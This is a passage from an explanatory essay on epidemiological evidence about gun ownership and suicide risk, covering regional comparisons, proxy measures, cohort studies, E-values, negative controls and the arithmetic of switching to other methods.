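| Guns double the risk: region A | 20% | 15 | 30 | 18 | 0.09 |
| Guns double the risk: region B | 50% | 8 | 16 | 12 | |
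| Guns have no effect: region C | 20% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.3 |
| Guns have no effect: region D | 50% | 16 | 16 | 16 | |

In regions A and B, gun owners have twice the suicide risk of non-owners. In region A, 20% of people own guns, and the suicide rate is 30 per 100,000 among owners and 15 among non-owners, which gives an overall rate of 18. In region B, 50% own guns, and the rates are 16 and 8, which gives an overall rate of 12. Region B has more guns but less suicide because its people were at lower risk to begin with. A line through the two points falls by 2 per 100,000 for every ten percentage points of ownership, from 22 at zero ownership to 2 at full ownership. The line implies that owning a gun removes about nine-tenths of the risk of suicide, when in both regions it doubles the risk.

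Regions C and D produce the opposite error. Owners and non-owners die at the same rate within each region, but region D has a higher rate for reasons unrelated to guns and also has more guns. The line rises from 6 at zero ownership to 26 at full ownership, a risk ratio of 4.3, even though guns have no effect. Given sound data, a case-control study inside any of the four regions would find the right answer because it compares people who share a baseline.

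Baselines differ among the real regions. The Mountain region has fewer handguns than East South Central but a higher suicide rate, 18.0 compared with 12.9. It also has the country's highest rate of suicide by other means, which handguns can't explain. Such differences bias the comparison if they are correlated with gun ownership. Distrust, the committee's example of a confounder, may well be correlated with it, since people report less trust in one another in states where a larger share of suicides involve guns.

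Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, but the number of places limits how many they can adjust for at once. Hemenway and Miller added regional rates of major depression and serious suicidal thoughts to their analysis. Neither was correlated with handgun ownership, and the association between handguns and suicide persisted. But with only nine regions, a single region can change a result substantially. Suicidal thoughts had a correlation of 0.68 with suicide across all nine regions and −0.11 without the Mountain region. The association between handguns and suicide remained when that region was removed. Kleck and Patterson had data on 170 cities, which let them include 38 control variables. With one statistical method they found more suicide in cities with more guns, and with another, designed to deal with reverse causation, they found no difference.

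Regional averages also don't show who has the guns. People at high risk of suicide may own guns at a different rate from everyone else, and the committee noted that this difference may vary with age, sex and psychiatric illness. Hemenway and Miller argued in 2002 that regional averages are less likely to mislead about guns than about other risk factors, because most people who die by gun suicide use a gun belonging to the family, and case-control studies find that a gun in the home is a risk factor. The argument is reasonable, but because it relies on those studies, the regional data can't be fully independent support for them.

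### Measuring ownership by proxy

Until 2001 no survey measured gun ownership in every state, and surveys still don't cover most counties. Researchers have therefore estimated ownership from subscriptions to *Guns & Ammo*, the share of homicides committed with a gun and, most often, the share of suicides committed with a gun. This last proxy became popular because it agrees best with the surveys, with a correlation of 0.93 across the nine regions and 0.81 across the states.

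The committee repeated the calculation for the 100 smaller areas from which the General Social Survey draws its respondents, and the correlation dropped to about 0.65. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so the proxy accounts for 86 percent of the variation in ownership across regions but only 42 percent across these areas. The proxy seems to work least well in small places, where researchers need it most. Some of the drop may come from error in the survey, since a small area has few respondents and its measured ownership is therefore uncertain. The proxy's relationship to ownership also varied with age and sex and changed between 1980 and 2000.

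A proxy can mislead even when it correlates highly with what it stands in for. Random errors in the proxy usually make an association look weaker than it is, while errors that follow some other trait, such as a local custom of hunting, can bias the result in either direction. The committee wrote that even under the best circumstances, a proxy shows the direction of a relationship but not its size.

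Using several proxies with different flaws can limit the damage. Briggs and Tabarrok combined the share of suicides by gun with fatal gun accidents and background checks on buyers, and separately counted Google searches for words such as "rifle". Each has an obvious flaw. In 2006, for example, Kentucky began requiring background checks for permits to carry a concealed gun, which greatly inflated its count of checks. But all of the proxies correlated above 0.8 with the state survey, and Kentucky's permit rule can't explain a result that also appears in Google searches.

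### Suicide on both sides of the equation

When the share of suicides by gun is used as a proxy for gun ownership, it can also be correlated with the suicide rate even if gun ownership plays no part. The share is gun suicides divided by all suicides, and the rate is all suicides divided by population, so the number of suicides appears in both.

The committee demonstrated this with a simulation of 1,000 invented places. The places averaged 10 gun suicides, 6 other suicides and a population of 50, in arbitrary units, and each figure varied randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 1. The committee then compared the share of suicides by gun with the suicide rate. The simulation did not include gun ownership, yet the share and the rate had a correlation of −0.29, and the fitted line had a slope of −0.18, far too steep to be chance in a sample of that size. A researcher who used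 the share as a measure of ownership would have concluded that gun owners are less likely to die by suicide.

The slope is negative because of how the extra suicides divide. An average place has 16 suicides, 10 of them by gun, which is a share of 62.5 percent. Both kinds vary by the same amount, so when a place has more than 16 suicides, on average only half of the extra ones are gun suicides. A place with 18 suicides will typically have 11 by gun, a share of 61.1 percent, and a place with 14 will typically have 9, a share of 64.3 percent. If S is the number of suicides,

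expected share by gun = (10 + (S − 16) ÷ 2) ÷ S = 1/2 + 2/S,

which falls as S rises. Places with more suicide therefore appear to have fewer guns.

The sign depends on the numbers the committee chose. As long as gun suicides and other suicides vary independently, and not too widely, the built-in correlation has the same sign as

(average of other suicides × variance of gun suicides) − (average of gun suicides × variance of other suicides).

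In the simulation this is 6 × 1 − 10 × 1, or −4. A full calculation of this kind gives a slope of about −0.15, and the committee's −0.18 is close enough that chance could explain the difference.

The result is different from the committee's example when the figures come from real American states. *Association of veteran suicide risk with state-level firearm ownership rates* (Morral, Schell and Scherling, 2024) compared veterans with other people of similar age and sex. Among the non-veterans, gun suicide averaged 17.6 per 100,000 and other suicide 9.9, with standard deviations across states of 7.2 and 2.4. Squaring these gives variances of 51.8 and 5.8, so the expression comes to 9.9 × 51.8 − 17.6 × 5.8, or about +410. If gun suicide varied between states for reasons other than ownership, the proxy would make guns look more dangerous than they are. The committee was right about the flaw,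 but its example probably understates the problem for researchers who report a positive association.

Miller's group had reported no built-in correlation in its own simulation, but the committee couldn't reproduce the simulation from the published description. Both results may be correct. When a count of rare events varies only by chance, its variance is about equal to its average, so the two halves of the expression cancel and leave no built-in correlation. We can't rely on that when comparing states, because gun suicide varies between states far more than chance would produce. Estimating AI use from the share of frauds committed with AI, and then comparing it with total fraud, would raise the same problem.

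Duggan avoided the circularity by using magazine subscriptions to estimate gun ownership, and also compared subscriptions with suicides by other means, which guns don't directly cause. If people use guns in place of other methods, those suicides should be less common where guns are common. If they are more common there, something other than guns is probably raising suicide of every kind. Among people aged 10 to 19, Duggan found that states with more subscribers had more suicides by other means, and concluded that an unmeasured factor was involved. Among people over 69, states with more subscribers had fewer such suicides, as expected if guns were replacing other methods. The committee replied that subscribers may not be typical gun owners and that Duggan had not adjusted for anything else.

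The check can expose confounding but can't rule it out. If suicides by other means are equally common in high-gun and low-gun places, there may be no confounding and no switching between methods. Or high-gun places may have a higher underlying risk of suicide, which adds as many suicides by other means as switching to guns removes.

### What later studies added

A government telephone survey asked about guns in all fifty states in 2001, 2002 and 2004, so comparisons of states no longer needed proxies for gun ownership. *Household Firearm Ownership and Rates of Suicide Across the 50 United States* (Miller, Lippmann and colleagues, 2007) used the survey and adjusted for serious mental illness and for alcohol and drug dependence. From 2000 to 2002, the 15 states with the most guns had 14,809 suicides, and the six states with the fewest had 8,052, in populations of similar size. The high-gun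 states had more gun suicides (9,749 compared with 2,606) but slightly fewer suicides by other means (5,060 compared with 5,446), so gun suicides more than accounted for the difference.

We can use the equation for regional rates to check this against the case-control studies. Household ownership was 47 percent in the first group of states and 15 percent in the second. If a gun multiplies the risk of suicide by 3.24 and the states are otherwise alike, the first group should have (0.47 × 3.24 + 0.53) ÷ (0.15 × 3.24 + 0.85) times as many suicides as the second, or 1.54 times. It had 1.84 times as many. So even if guns cause all of the association in the case-control studies, either the states differ in some other way that affects suicide or one of the estimates is inaccurate.

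The same research group tested several candidates for that other difference. In 2013 it found that the number of suicide attempts was about the same in high-gun and low-gun states, although nearly twice as many people died by suicide in the high-gun states. *Explaining geographic patterns of suicide in the US* (Opoliner, Azrael and colleagues, 2014) compared gun ownership with antidepressant prescriptions as explanations for the differences between states, and only ownership explained them. Rural life is another candidate, since rural areas have more guns and may be more isolated or further from a hospital, but a comparison of only large metropolitan areas also found more suicide where there were more guns. Over 12 years the high-gun areas had 18,674 more suicides than the low-gun areas, and gun suicides accounted for 18,526 of that difference.

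Researchers outside this group have disagreed about total suicide. Briggs and Tabarrok used the state survey with data for 2000 to 2009 and analysed gun suicide, other suicide and total suicide separately. They found that some people switch methods, but that higher gun ownership was still associated with more suicide overall. The association held when they tried to isolate differences in ownership with causes unrelated to suicide. The criminologist Gary Kleck also used survey measures in *Macro-Level Research on the Effect of Firearms Prevalence on Suicide Rates* (2019), but found no significant effect on total suicide. He also reviewed the earlier studies and faulted them for small samples of large and varied areas, invalid measures of ownership and too few controls. He judged that the soundest of them show an effect only on gun suicide.

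Those criticisms overlap with the committee's, but adding controls does not always improve an analysis. In the study of veterans, a model with 21 characteristics of each state gave estimates similar in direction and rough size to those from a model with only two, but much less precise. With only fifty states, adjusting for many characteristics can hide a real effect, while adjusting for very few can make some other difference between states look like an effect of guns.

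In the simpler model, an increase in household ownership from 35.3 to 52.3 percent was associated with 3.31 more suicides per 100,000 among the matched non-veterans (1.11 to 5.77). This combines 5.77 more gun suicides with 2.46 fewer suicides by other means. If the second figure reflects people switching methods, switching offset about two-fifths of the increase in gun suicides. The comparable figure for veterans was 4.35 more suicides in total. The pattern therefore appears in two groups with different experience of guns, but both live in the same states and share whatever else is distinctive about those states.

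Kleck and Tyler Lane, a researcher at Monash University in Australia, disagree about comparisons of countries. Kleck compared 194 countries and found that gun ownership was associated with gun suicide but not with total suicide or suicide by other means. Lane (2022) repeated the analysis and couldn't reproduce the main result. With worldwide estimates of gun ownership from the Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, countries with more guns had more suicide overall. With Kleck's other two measures, there was still no association, but one was the share of suicides by gun, which is circular here too, and the other covered only the European Union.

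Lane's *Associations between firearm and suicide rates* also objects on logical grounds that if guns change only the method, suicide by other means should be lower where guns are common, which Kleck hadn't found. Total suicide is the sum of gun suicide and suicide by other means, so if the first rises and the second stays the same, the total has to rise. Michael Anestis, who directs a gun-violence research centre at Rutgers University, sided with Lane in *Firearm access and suicide rates*. Lane's correction removes a piece of evidence against an effect but adds less evidence for one, because countries differ in their underlying suicide rates at least as much as regions C and D do.

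Following the same groups over time can help show whether gun ownership rises before gun suicide or after it, which a comparison at a single point in time can't. In *Household Firearm Ownership and Firearm Mortality*, Morral, Agniel and colleagues (2024) divided each state's population into 16 groups by sex, race, marital status and urban or rural residence, and followed them from 1990 to 2019. They tested whether ownership in one two-year period predicted gun suicide in the next, after accounting for the group's existing rate, and whether gun suicide predicted later ownership. Groups with more guns went on to have larger increases in gun suicide. Over eight years, the gap between the tenth of groups with the most guns and the tenth with the fewest would grow by 1.93 gun suicides per 100,000, about a quarter of the national rate. High rates of gun suicide did not lead to more gun ownership.

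That counts against the idea that whole communities acquire guns because they have more suicide. Duggan's check, however, showed that higher ownership also preceded increases in suicide by other means. These were about 40 percent as large as the increases in gun suicide, whereas substitution would predict a decrease. The researchers suggest that one suicide may prompt others by different means, or that some wider social change may explain all of these changes. Their ownership figures also draw partly on the share of suicides by gun in each group, so some of the circularity remains.

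Comparing smaller areas reduces averaging. In *State Gun Laws and County-Level Firearm-Related Suicide Rates*, De Sousa Lima Azevedo and Siegel (2026) studied eight kinds of gun law from 2000 to 2023 in 637 counties with about three-quarters of the American population. They gave each county its own baseline, so lasting differences between counties can't explain the results. Five of the eight kinds of law were associated with reductions in gun suicide of 6.7 to 13.5 percent. However, the study examined laws rather than ownership, and a reduction in gun suicide was not in dispute.

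David Hemenway, who worked on many of the Harvard studies, thinks critics go wrong by judging each design alone. According to a list of publications from the Harvard School of Public Health, he argued in a 2014 commentary that population-level studies, added to the case-control studies, make the case overwhelming. His argument is sensible because the two designs are prone to different errors. A case-control study may be wrong because a relative forgot about a gun, but that can't explain why Wyoming has more suicides than Massachusetts. Similarly, differences between those states can't explain a difference between neighbours in Seattle. Combining the designs doesn't correct an error they share, though, and an obvious possibility is that people who keep guns are also, for some unmeasured reason, more prone to suicide. They would then die by suicide more often than their neighbours, and the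 states where many of them live would have higher rates.

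## How to test whether gun owners were at higher risk anyway

Researchers have tested for reverse causation and confounding by looking for patterns that should appear if guns cause the extra suicides among owners, but not if owners were simply at higher risk. Interviewing more families or comparing more states can't rule out either explanation.

### Suicides soon after a purchase

If people buy guns in order to die, their deaths should cluster shortly after the purchase. Wintemute, Wright and colleagues (1999) found a large cluster of this kind when they compared 238,292 people who bought a handgun in California in 1991 with the state's adult population through 1996. In the first week after purchase, the buyers' rate of gun suicide was 57 times that of the adult population. The Los Angeles Times (1999) put the buyers' rate at about 650 per 100,000 per year, which amounts to only about 30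 deaths among them in their first week.

The excess shrank afterwards, but for the next five years the buyers' rate of gun suicide was still at least twice the general rate, according to UC Davis' *Study Shows Suicide Is the Leading Cause of Death for Gun Buyers* (1999). Of the buyers who died by gun suicide during the six years, 13.7 percent of the men and 25 percent of the women died within a month of buying.

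Cummings and Koepsell, in *The Association Between the Purchase of a Handgun and Homicide or Suicide*, found a smaller excess risk of suicide that also lasted. They matched each of 353 members of a Washington State health plan who had died by suicide between 1980 and 1992 with five other members, and searched the state's handgun records for purchases by these people or their families. *Firearms and Suicide* reports that 24.6 percent of those who died had a purchase on record, compared with 15.1 percent of the controls, and that the adjusted risk ratio was 1.9 (1.4 to 2.5). If we ignore the matching, the odds ratio is about 5 for a first purchase within the past year and about 1.7 for an earlier one. The median time between the first handgun purchase and a gun suicide was 10.7 years.

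These figures limit how much of the overall association reverse causation could explain. Handguns bought within the past year accounted for about 5 percent of suicides in California and 3 percent in the Washington health plan. In Kellermann's study, relatives reported that 3 percent of the people who died had bought a gun in the two weeks before death. Counting all of them as people without a gun would lower that study's unadjusted odds ratio from about 2.7 to 2.3. The committee warned that records of legal handgun sales give only a lower bound.

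A plan the buyer had on the day of purchase can't easily explain an excess of suicides that lasts for years. A lasting trait such as chronic depression still could, and neither study measured psychiatric illness. The Los Angeles Times reported that a history of violence or of alcohol or drug abuse was probably less common among Wintemute's buyers, who had to pass a background check. That makes such a history less likely to explain the excess, but a background check screens out few people with depression. In a study of AI misuse, lasting criminal intent could produce a similar long-term excess.

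### Following 26 million Californians

Studdert's team filled some of these gaps by observing people before and after their first recorded purchase. They linked 13 roughly yearly copies of California's voter register to the state's handgun records since 1985 and to its death records, so they didn't rely on relatives' memories. The study ran from October 2004 to December 2016 and left out anyone who already had a handgun on record. They followed the remaining 26.3 million adults for 6.9 years on average, and 676,425 of them acquired a handgun during the study.

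The team compared owners with non-owners in the same small neighbourhood and adjusted for age, sex, race and ownership of rifles or shotguns. They reported hazard ratios, which compare two groups' death rates over the course of a study. For an outcome as rare as suicide, a hazard ratio is close to a risk ratio. The rates below are unadjusted and are given per 100,000 people a year.

| | Owners | Non-owners | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
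|---|---|---|---|
| All suicides | 47.7 | 9.4 | 3.67 (3.46 to 3.89) |
| All suicides, men | 49.6 | 14.8 | 3.34 (3.13 to 3.56) |
| All suicides, women | 39.7 | 5.2 | 7.16 (6.22 to 8.24) |
| Gun suicides | 42.3 | 3.1 | 9.08 (8.48 to 9.73) |
| Other suicides | 5.4 | 6.3 | 0.68 (0.58 to 0.80) |

The hazard ratio for women is more than twice the one for men, but the unadjusted risk difference is about 35 more suicides per 100,000 owners a year for each sex. Women's ratio is higher because women without handguns have a much lower suicide rate than men without them.

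Owners did not have a higher rate of suicide by other methods than non-owners. As in Duggan's check on the states, that counts against confounding, unless owners who would otherwise have used another method used a gun instead and so hid an excess. Suppose that owning a handgun changed only the method, so that owners would have had the same suicide rate of 47.7 per 100,000 without one. About two-thirds of non-owners' suicides did not involve a gun. If the same share had applied to owners, their rate of suicide by other methods would have been about 32 per 100,000, but it was 5.4. So for confounding to explain everything, owners would have needed about five times the risk of non-owners to begin with, and more than four-fifths of those who would have died by another method would have had to use a gun instead.

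The timing of gun suicides among owners resembled what Wintemute had found.

| Time since applying to buy | Gun suicides | Share of owners' gun suicides | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 days | 1 | 0.1% | 4.6 |
| 11 to 30 days | 172 | 14.3% | 100.1 |
| 31 to 90 days | 154 | 12.8% | 16.6 |
| 91 to 365 days | 251 | 20.9% | 12.4 |
| Second and third years | 309 | 25.8% | 5.4 |
| Fourth to sixth years | 194 | 16.2% | 1.6 |
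| Seventh year onwards | 119 | 9.9% | 2.6 |

California makes buyers wait ten days before they can take a gun home, which explains the low figure in the first row. The peak just afterwards probably reflects reverse causation, at least in part, as the researchers accept. But 52 percent of owners' gun suicides came after the first year, when a plan made before the purchase is a less plausible explanation. That share is less striking given that about four-fifths of the time the researchers observed owners also came after the first year.

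The long-term excess in total suicide is less certain than the excess in gun suicide. The overall hazard ratios of 9.08 for gun suicide, 0.68 for other suicides and 3.67 for all suicides are consistent if guns account for about 35.6 percent of suicides among comparable non-owners. If we also assume that owners' hazard ratio for other suicides stayed at 0.68, the ratio for total suicide would be about 2.3 in the second and third years, 1.0 in the fourth to sixth, and 1.4 after that. The unadjusted rates suggest a larger lasting effect. In the fourth to sixth years, owners had 18.6 gun suicides per 100,000 a year, while non-owners had 9.4 suicides of any kind, or about 12.7 if we reweight them to have the same proportion of men as owners.

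### Causes of death that a gun should not affect

A negative control is an outcome or group that the exposure shouldn't affect. Owning a handgun doesn't cause lung cancer, so if owners died of it more often than comparable non-owners, it would probably be because they smoked more, and smokers have a higher risk of suicide. Studdert's team had no records of smoking, drinking or drug use, so they used three causes of death to look for differences in these habits.

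| Cause of death | Related habit | Hazard ratio for owners (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer, ages 50 and over | Smoking | 0.86 (0.79 to 0.93) |
| Alcoholic liver disease | Heavy drinking | 0.83 (0.72 to 0.95) |
| Endocarditis, an infection of the heart | Injecting drugs | 1.60 (0.93 to 2.76) |

Owners died less often of lung cancer and alcoholic liver disease, so heavier smoking and drinking are unlikely to explain their suicides. The result for endocarditis is unclear because the interval around its ratio of 1.60 runs from slightly fewer deaths among owners to nearly three times as many. Even if that ratio were entirely due to bias, and the same bias affected the suicide ratio of 3.67, dividing 3.67 by 1.60 would leave a ratio of 2.3. Dividing by 2.76, the top of the interval, would leave 1.3.

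Owners' death rate from all causes was also lower, at 0.80 times that of non-owners. The researchers attribute this to buyers being richer and healthier than average, because handguns cost money and buyers have to be well enough to visit a dealer. The two ratios below 1 aren't evidence that handguns protect people from disease. If being richer and healthier also lowers buyers' risk of suicide, the comparison makes handguns look safer than they are.

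These controls detect long-standing habits better than recent problems. Lung cancer and liver disease usually take many years to develop, so these figures would miss someone who recently started drinking heavily after losing a job. They would also miss someone who was depressed but didn't smoke, drink or inject drugs. The team had no records of mental illness and relied on national surveys, which have found similar rates of depression, suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts among people with and without guns.

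### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Researchers can't adjust for something they haven't measured, but they can calculate how large its influence would have to be. Suppose that a hidden factor is *a* times as common among owners as among non-owners, and multiplies the risk of suicide by *b*. If guns have no effect, the largest risk ratio that this factor could produce by itself is

ab ÷ (a + b − 1).

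The E-value, which the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele helped develop, is the answer when *a* and *b* are equal. Calling both of them E and setting E² ÷ (2E − 1) equal to the observed risk ratio, RR, gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For the overall result in California, the E-value is 3.67 + √(3.67 × 2.67) = 6.80. A factor that was 6.8 times as common among owners and also multiplied the risk of suicide by 6.8 could explain the whole association. The E-value is 6.14 for men and 13.80 for women.

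A factor can also have a weaker link to gun ownership if it has a stronger link to suicide, or the reverse. One that multiplied the risk of suicide by 100 would only have to be 3.8 times as common among owners. Few habits or illnesses raise the risk nearly that much, but an intention to die might, so the timing of the deaths matters even with an E-value this high. An E-value also can't be more reliable than the ratio used to calculate it. Cummings and Koepsell's ratio of 1.9 gives an E-value of 3.2, and the New Zealand odds ratio of 1.4 gives 2.1. E-values don't account for bias from faulty records or badly chosen controls.

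In 2016 Matthew Miller and two colleagues applied a related method to four influential studies. According to The Trace, a news outlet that covers gun violence, they concluded that a hidden factor would have to raise the risk of suicide at least fivefold to explain the association. Miller thought it "absurd that such a confounder could actually exist". The National Research Council had suggested isolation and mistrust as possible confounders, but isolation roughly doubles the risk, and Miller's team found no study showing that mistrust raises it. Psychiatric and substance use disorders raise it much more, but they are no more common among gun owners than among other people.

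This is a good argument that no single known factor explains the whole association, but a factor could still explain part of it, and several could act together. If isolation doubled the risk of suicide and were twice as common among owners, it could produce a ratio of up to 1.33 by itself, which would reduce the pooled odds ratio of 3.24 to about 2.4. That difference would matter to policymakers deciding what a restriction is worth.

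For adolescents, researchers have measured many of the likely differences directly. *Firearms and Suicide* describes two studies in which adolescents who reported access to a gun at home also reported more suicidal thoughts and behaviour. It suggests that suicidal teenagers might be readier to mention a gun, that parents who own guns might be more distant, or that a heritable trait might make parents more likely to own guns and their children more likely to be suicidal. *Firearm access and adolescent suicide risk* (Swanson, Eyllon and colleagues, 2020) measured such differences using a national survey of 10,123 Americans aged 13 to 18. Among those with a gun at home, 6.0 percent had ever planned or attempted suicide, compared with 4.4 percent of the others. Major depression was about equally common in the two groups, at 10.5 and 10.8 percent respectively.

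They then recalculated the odds ratio of 4.4 from Brent's 1993 study. If a factor multiplies the risk of suicide by *k*, and its share is *p* among adolescents with a gun at home and *q* among the others, then

adjusted ratio = 4.4 ÷ [(pk + 1 − p) ÷ (qk + 1 − q)].

Adjusting for past suicide plans or attempts changed the estimate most. If they multiply the risk by ten, the ratio falls from 4.4 to 3.99 (4.4 ÷ (1.540 ÷ 1.396)). Adjusting for some other factors, such as specific phobias, raised the estimate because they were more common in homes without guns. When the team assumed that every factor multiplied the risk by ten, independently of the others, the ratio fell to 3.1.

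They called this assumption extreme, and for most of the conditions it probably is. But the ratio of 3.1 includes factors that raise the estimate as well as factors that lower it. If only the factors that lower it had such strong effects, the ratio would be about 2.2. The survey may also have missed the trait that matters. *Carrying Firearms and Suicide Risk Among Adolescents* raises the possibility that teenagers who carry a gun have less fear of death as well as easier access to a gun, and a list of psychiatric diagnoses wouldn't measure fear of death.

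### People who live with someone else's gun

Another way to account for the buyer's intentions is to study people who didn't buy the gun, such as Brent's adolescents. In *Suicide deaths among women in California living with handgun owners*, Miller, Zhang and colleagues followed 9.5 million women who owned no guns and, at the start, lived with at least one other adult in a home without handguns. During the study, 331,968 of these women had a household member who acquired a handgun.

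Women living with a new handgun owner died by suicide at 1.43 times the rate of women in handgun-free homes (1.11 to 1.84). The ratio was 4.32 for suicide by gun (2.89 to 6.46) and 0.90 for suicide by other methods (0.63 to 1.27). Because someone else bought the gun, the women's own plans for suicide probably don't explain the difference, but the purchase might coincide with something that affects everyone in the home, such as violence or a failing marriage.

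The 43 percent increase is much smaller than the sevenfold ratio for women who own a handgun. Guns account for only a small share of suicides among women with no handgun in the home, so in both groups even a large increase in gun suicide raises the total only modestly. The difference is larger for gun suicide alone, where the ratio was 4.32 for women living with an owner and 35.15 for women who were owners. Some of that gap may exist because a woman can't always get to a partner's gun, and some may come from the reverse causation and confounding that this study was designed to avoid.

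The study reduces one kind of bias, but its result is more sensitive to others. The ratio of 1.43 has an E-value of 2.2, and the lower end of its confidence interval has one of only about 1.5. A fairly ordinary household problem could be that strong. If these women's suicide rate without a handgun in the home was close to the main cohort's 5.2 per 100,000, the increase would be about 2.2 deaths a year per 100,000 women living with a new owner, or one for every 45,000.

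### When the control outcome changes too

Most of the negative controls in the California cohort supported its main result, but those in a study of gun laws weakened that study's main result. Child access prevention laws hold gun owners responsible if a minor gets a gun that they did not store securely. States with strict gun laws usually have fewer guns, so *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* considers only studies that compare suicide before and after a law changes. In *Adolescent suicide, household firearm ownership, and the effects of child access prevention*, Kivisto, Gurnell and colleagues (2021) analysed state suicide rates from 1991 to 2017 with a fixed-effects model. They found that safe storage laws were associated with a 13 percent reduction in adolescent gun suicide, a rate ratio of 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97).

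But adolescent suicides by other methods also fell by 9 percent, and a law about locking guns away from children has no obvious way to prevent those. Adult gun suicides fell by 6 percent, but most adults who die by gun suicide are men, and men in homes with guns nearly always own them, so they can open the locks. MacAllister, Miller and Swanson (2025) treated both reductions as signs of bias and corrected for them in *The effect of child access prevention laws on adolescent suicide*.

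If the true effect on non-gun suicide is zero, the ratio of 0.913 in that group is entirely bias. If adolescent gun suicide has the same bias, dividing by that ratio corrects the estimate to 0.87 ÷ 0.913, or about 0.95 (0.85 to 1.07). With adult gun suicide as the control, the corrected ratio is 0.87 ÷ 0.944, or 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03). The estimated benefit falls from 13 percent to 5 or 8 percent, depending on the control, and both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect.

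The result depends on whether these are good controls. One suicide may prompt others, so a law that prevented gun suicides could also prevent some by other methods. Locked guns might also protect adults who live with an owner but don't have the key. If either happened, dividing by the control estimate removes some of the law's real benefit. MacAllister and colleagues expected these side effects to be much smaller than the effect on adolescent gun suicide, but the estimated reductions were similar in size.

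The laws could have a small effect even if access has a large one, because about half of gun owners don't know whether their state has such a law, and owners in states that have one are no more likely to lock up their guns. Miller and Swanson had earlier argued that a gun at home greatly increases the risk of suicide. Here they applied the same kind of test to a gun law that follows from that view, and the result was worse than before.

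Owners who give up their guns pose a harder problem. In 2023 the California researchers studied 523,182 people who had owned a single handgun for at least three months, a minimum set to exclude people who had bought a gun intending suicide. Each month, they compared owners who gave up the handgun with owners who kept it, adjusting for age, sex, race, length of ownership and type of neighbourhood. If handguns raise the risk of suicide, we would expect a lower suicide rate among those who gave theirs up. The table shows the estimated risks per 10,000 people over five years.

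| | Gave up the handgun | Kept it | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suicides | 25.6 | 15.2 | 1.68 (1.05 to 2.40) |
| Gun suicides | 6.3 | 12.9 | 0.49 (0.11 to 0.99) |
| Other suicides | 16.8 | 2.4 | 7.16 (3.69 to 12.11) |
| Accidental overdoses | 16.4 | 4.8 | 3.43 (1.75 to 5.70) |
| Deaths from all causes | 384.4 | 234.2 | 1.64 (1.42 to 1.86) |

(The team estimated each row separately, so gun suicides and other suicides don't add up exactly to the total.)

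People who gave up their handguns had half the rate of gun suicide of those who kept them, but their total suicide rate was two-thirds higher, so the two measures taken separately would suggest opposite conclusions about whether giving up a handgun reduces risk. Switching to other methods can't explain the increase in the total. Gun suicides were lower by 6.6 per 10,000, so switching could have raised other suicides by at most 6.6, but they were higher by 14.5. Accidental overdoses were also more than three times as common, and giving up a gun is very unlikely to cause those.

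The researchers concluded that people who gave up their handguns were already at much higher risk. Some may have been ill, addicted or short of money, and others may have given up the gun because they or their families were worried. But in a 2015 national survey, fewer than one in ten people who had got rid of all their guns mentioned safety as a reason. The researchers tried to correct for the difference in risk by assuming a hidden factor that would explain the extra overdoses. Depending on how strong they assumed this factor to be, the corrected risk ratio for total suicide ranged from 0.15, a very large benefit, to 1.06, no benefit. There were only 31 suicides in the group that gave up their handguns.

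If giving up a handgun can be a sign of a crisis, buying one may be too. Such a crisis could raise the risk of suicide for months or years even if the buyer had not planned to die, so the peak in the first weeks would reflect only part of the bias. Rates of lung cancer and liver disease would be slow to reflect the crisis, and when a partner buys the gun, both people may be living through the same one. But a crisis would have to be both very common among buyers and very dangerous to account for all of the excess suicides, so the remaining doubt is mostly about how much of the excess is due to the gun. Researchers could test this directly by linking the California data to records of psychiatric care, divorce and job loss before each purchase.

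## How to count people who switch to another method

Even if a gun raises its owner's risk of suicide, a law that removes guns saves only the people who would not have died by another method. Gun suicides and total suicides can move in opposite directions. In the United States, gun suicides rose from 27,300 in 2023 to 27,593 in 2024, according to the Violence Policy Center, which campaigns for gun control, while all suicides fell from 49,316 to 48,824. Someone who counted only gun suicides would wrongly conclude that suicide had increased that year.

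Some evaluations of gun laws have looked only at gun suicides. A prominent 1991 study of Washington, D.C., reported a significant fall in gun suicides after the city banned handguns. But as *Firearms and Suicide* points out, it didn't report whether the trend in total suicides had changed significantly.

A study that compares people who died by different methods has the same gap. In *Firearm Storage and Firearm Suicide*, Matthew Miller's group studied Americans who had died by suicide in 1993 and lived in a home with guns. All seven adolescents who died by another method came from homes where every gun was locked, compared with 17 of the 43 who died by gun. Among adults, locking made no clear difference. The result for adolescents suggests that locks keep young people away from guns. But because the study includes only people who died, the data would look the same if every adolescent who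 couldn't get to a locked gun had died by another method.

### The arithmetic of switching

Suppose that N people would have attempted suicide with a gun but can no longer get one. Let p1 be the chance that an attempt with a gun is fatal, s the share of these people who switch to another method, and p2 the chance that an attempt with the substitute is fatal. With guns available, N × p1 of them die. Without guns, N × s of them switch and N × s × p2 die. The difference is

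deaths prevented = N(p1 − s × p2).

N, the number of people who would have attempted suicide with a gun, is much smaller than the number who lose access, since most owners would never have attempted suicide. New handgun owners in California had 42.3 gun suicides per 100,000 a year. If nine in ten attempts with a gun are fatal, N would be about 47 a year for every 100,000 such owners.

The table shows the deaths prevented among 1,000 people who would have used a gun, with p1 at 90 percent.

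| | Substitute equally often fatal (p2 = 90%) | Substitute half as often fatal (p2 = 45%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone switches | 0 | 450 |
| Half switch | 450 | 675 |
| Nobody switches | 900 | 900 |

If everyone switches to an equally lethal method, the restriction prevents no deaths. If everyone switches to a method half as lethal, it prevents half of the 900 deaths, even though it deters no attempts. A restriction increases deaths only if s × p2 is greater than p1, which requires a substitute more lethal than a gun.

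The formula can also be written as N(p1 − p2) + N(1 − s)p2. The first term is the gain from less dangerous attempts, which corresponds to the Council's instrumentality hypothesis. The second is the gain from people who make no attempt, which corresponds to its induction hypothesis.

The 90 percent figure for guns is realistic. The Violence Policy Center cites a study of American suicide attempts from 2007 to 2014 in which about 90 percent of attempts with a gun were fatal, compared with fewer than 9 percent of all attempts. That overall rate is too low to use as p2, because people who would have used a gun may be more determined than the average person who attempts suicide, and because p2 should also include the chance that someone survives and dies in a later attempt. The 45 percent in the table is therefore set well above the average, but it is only an illustration.

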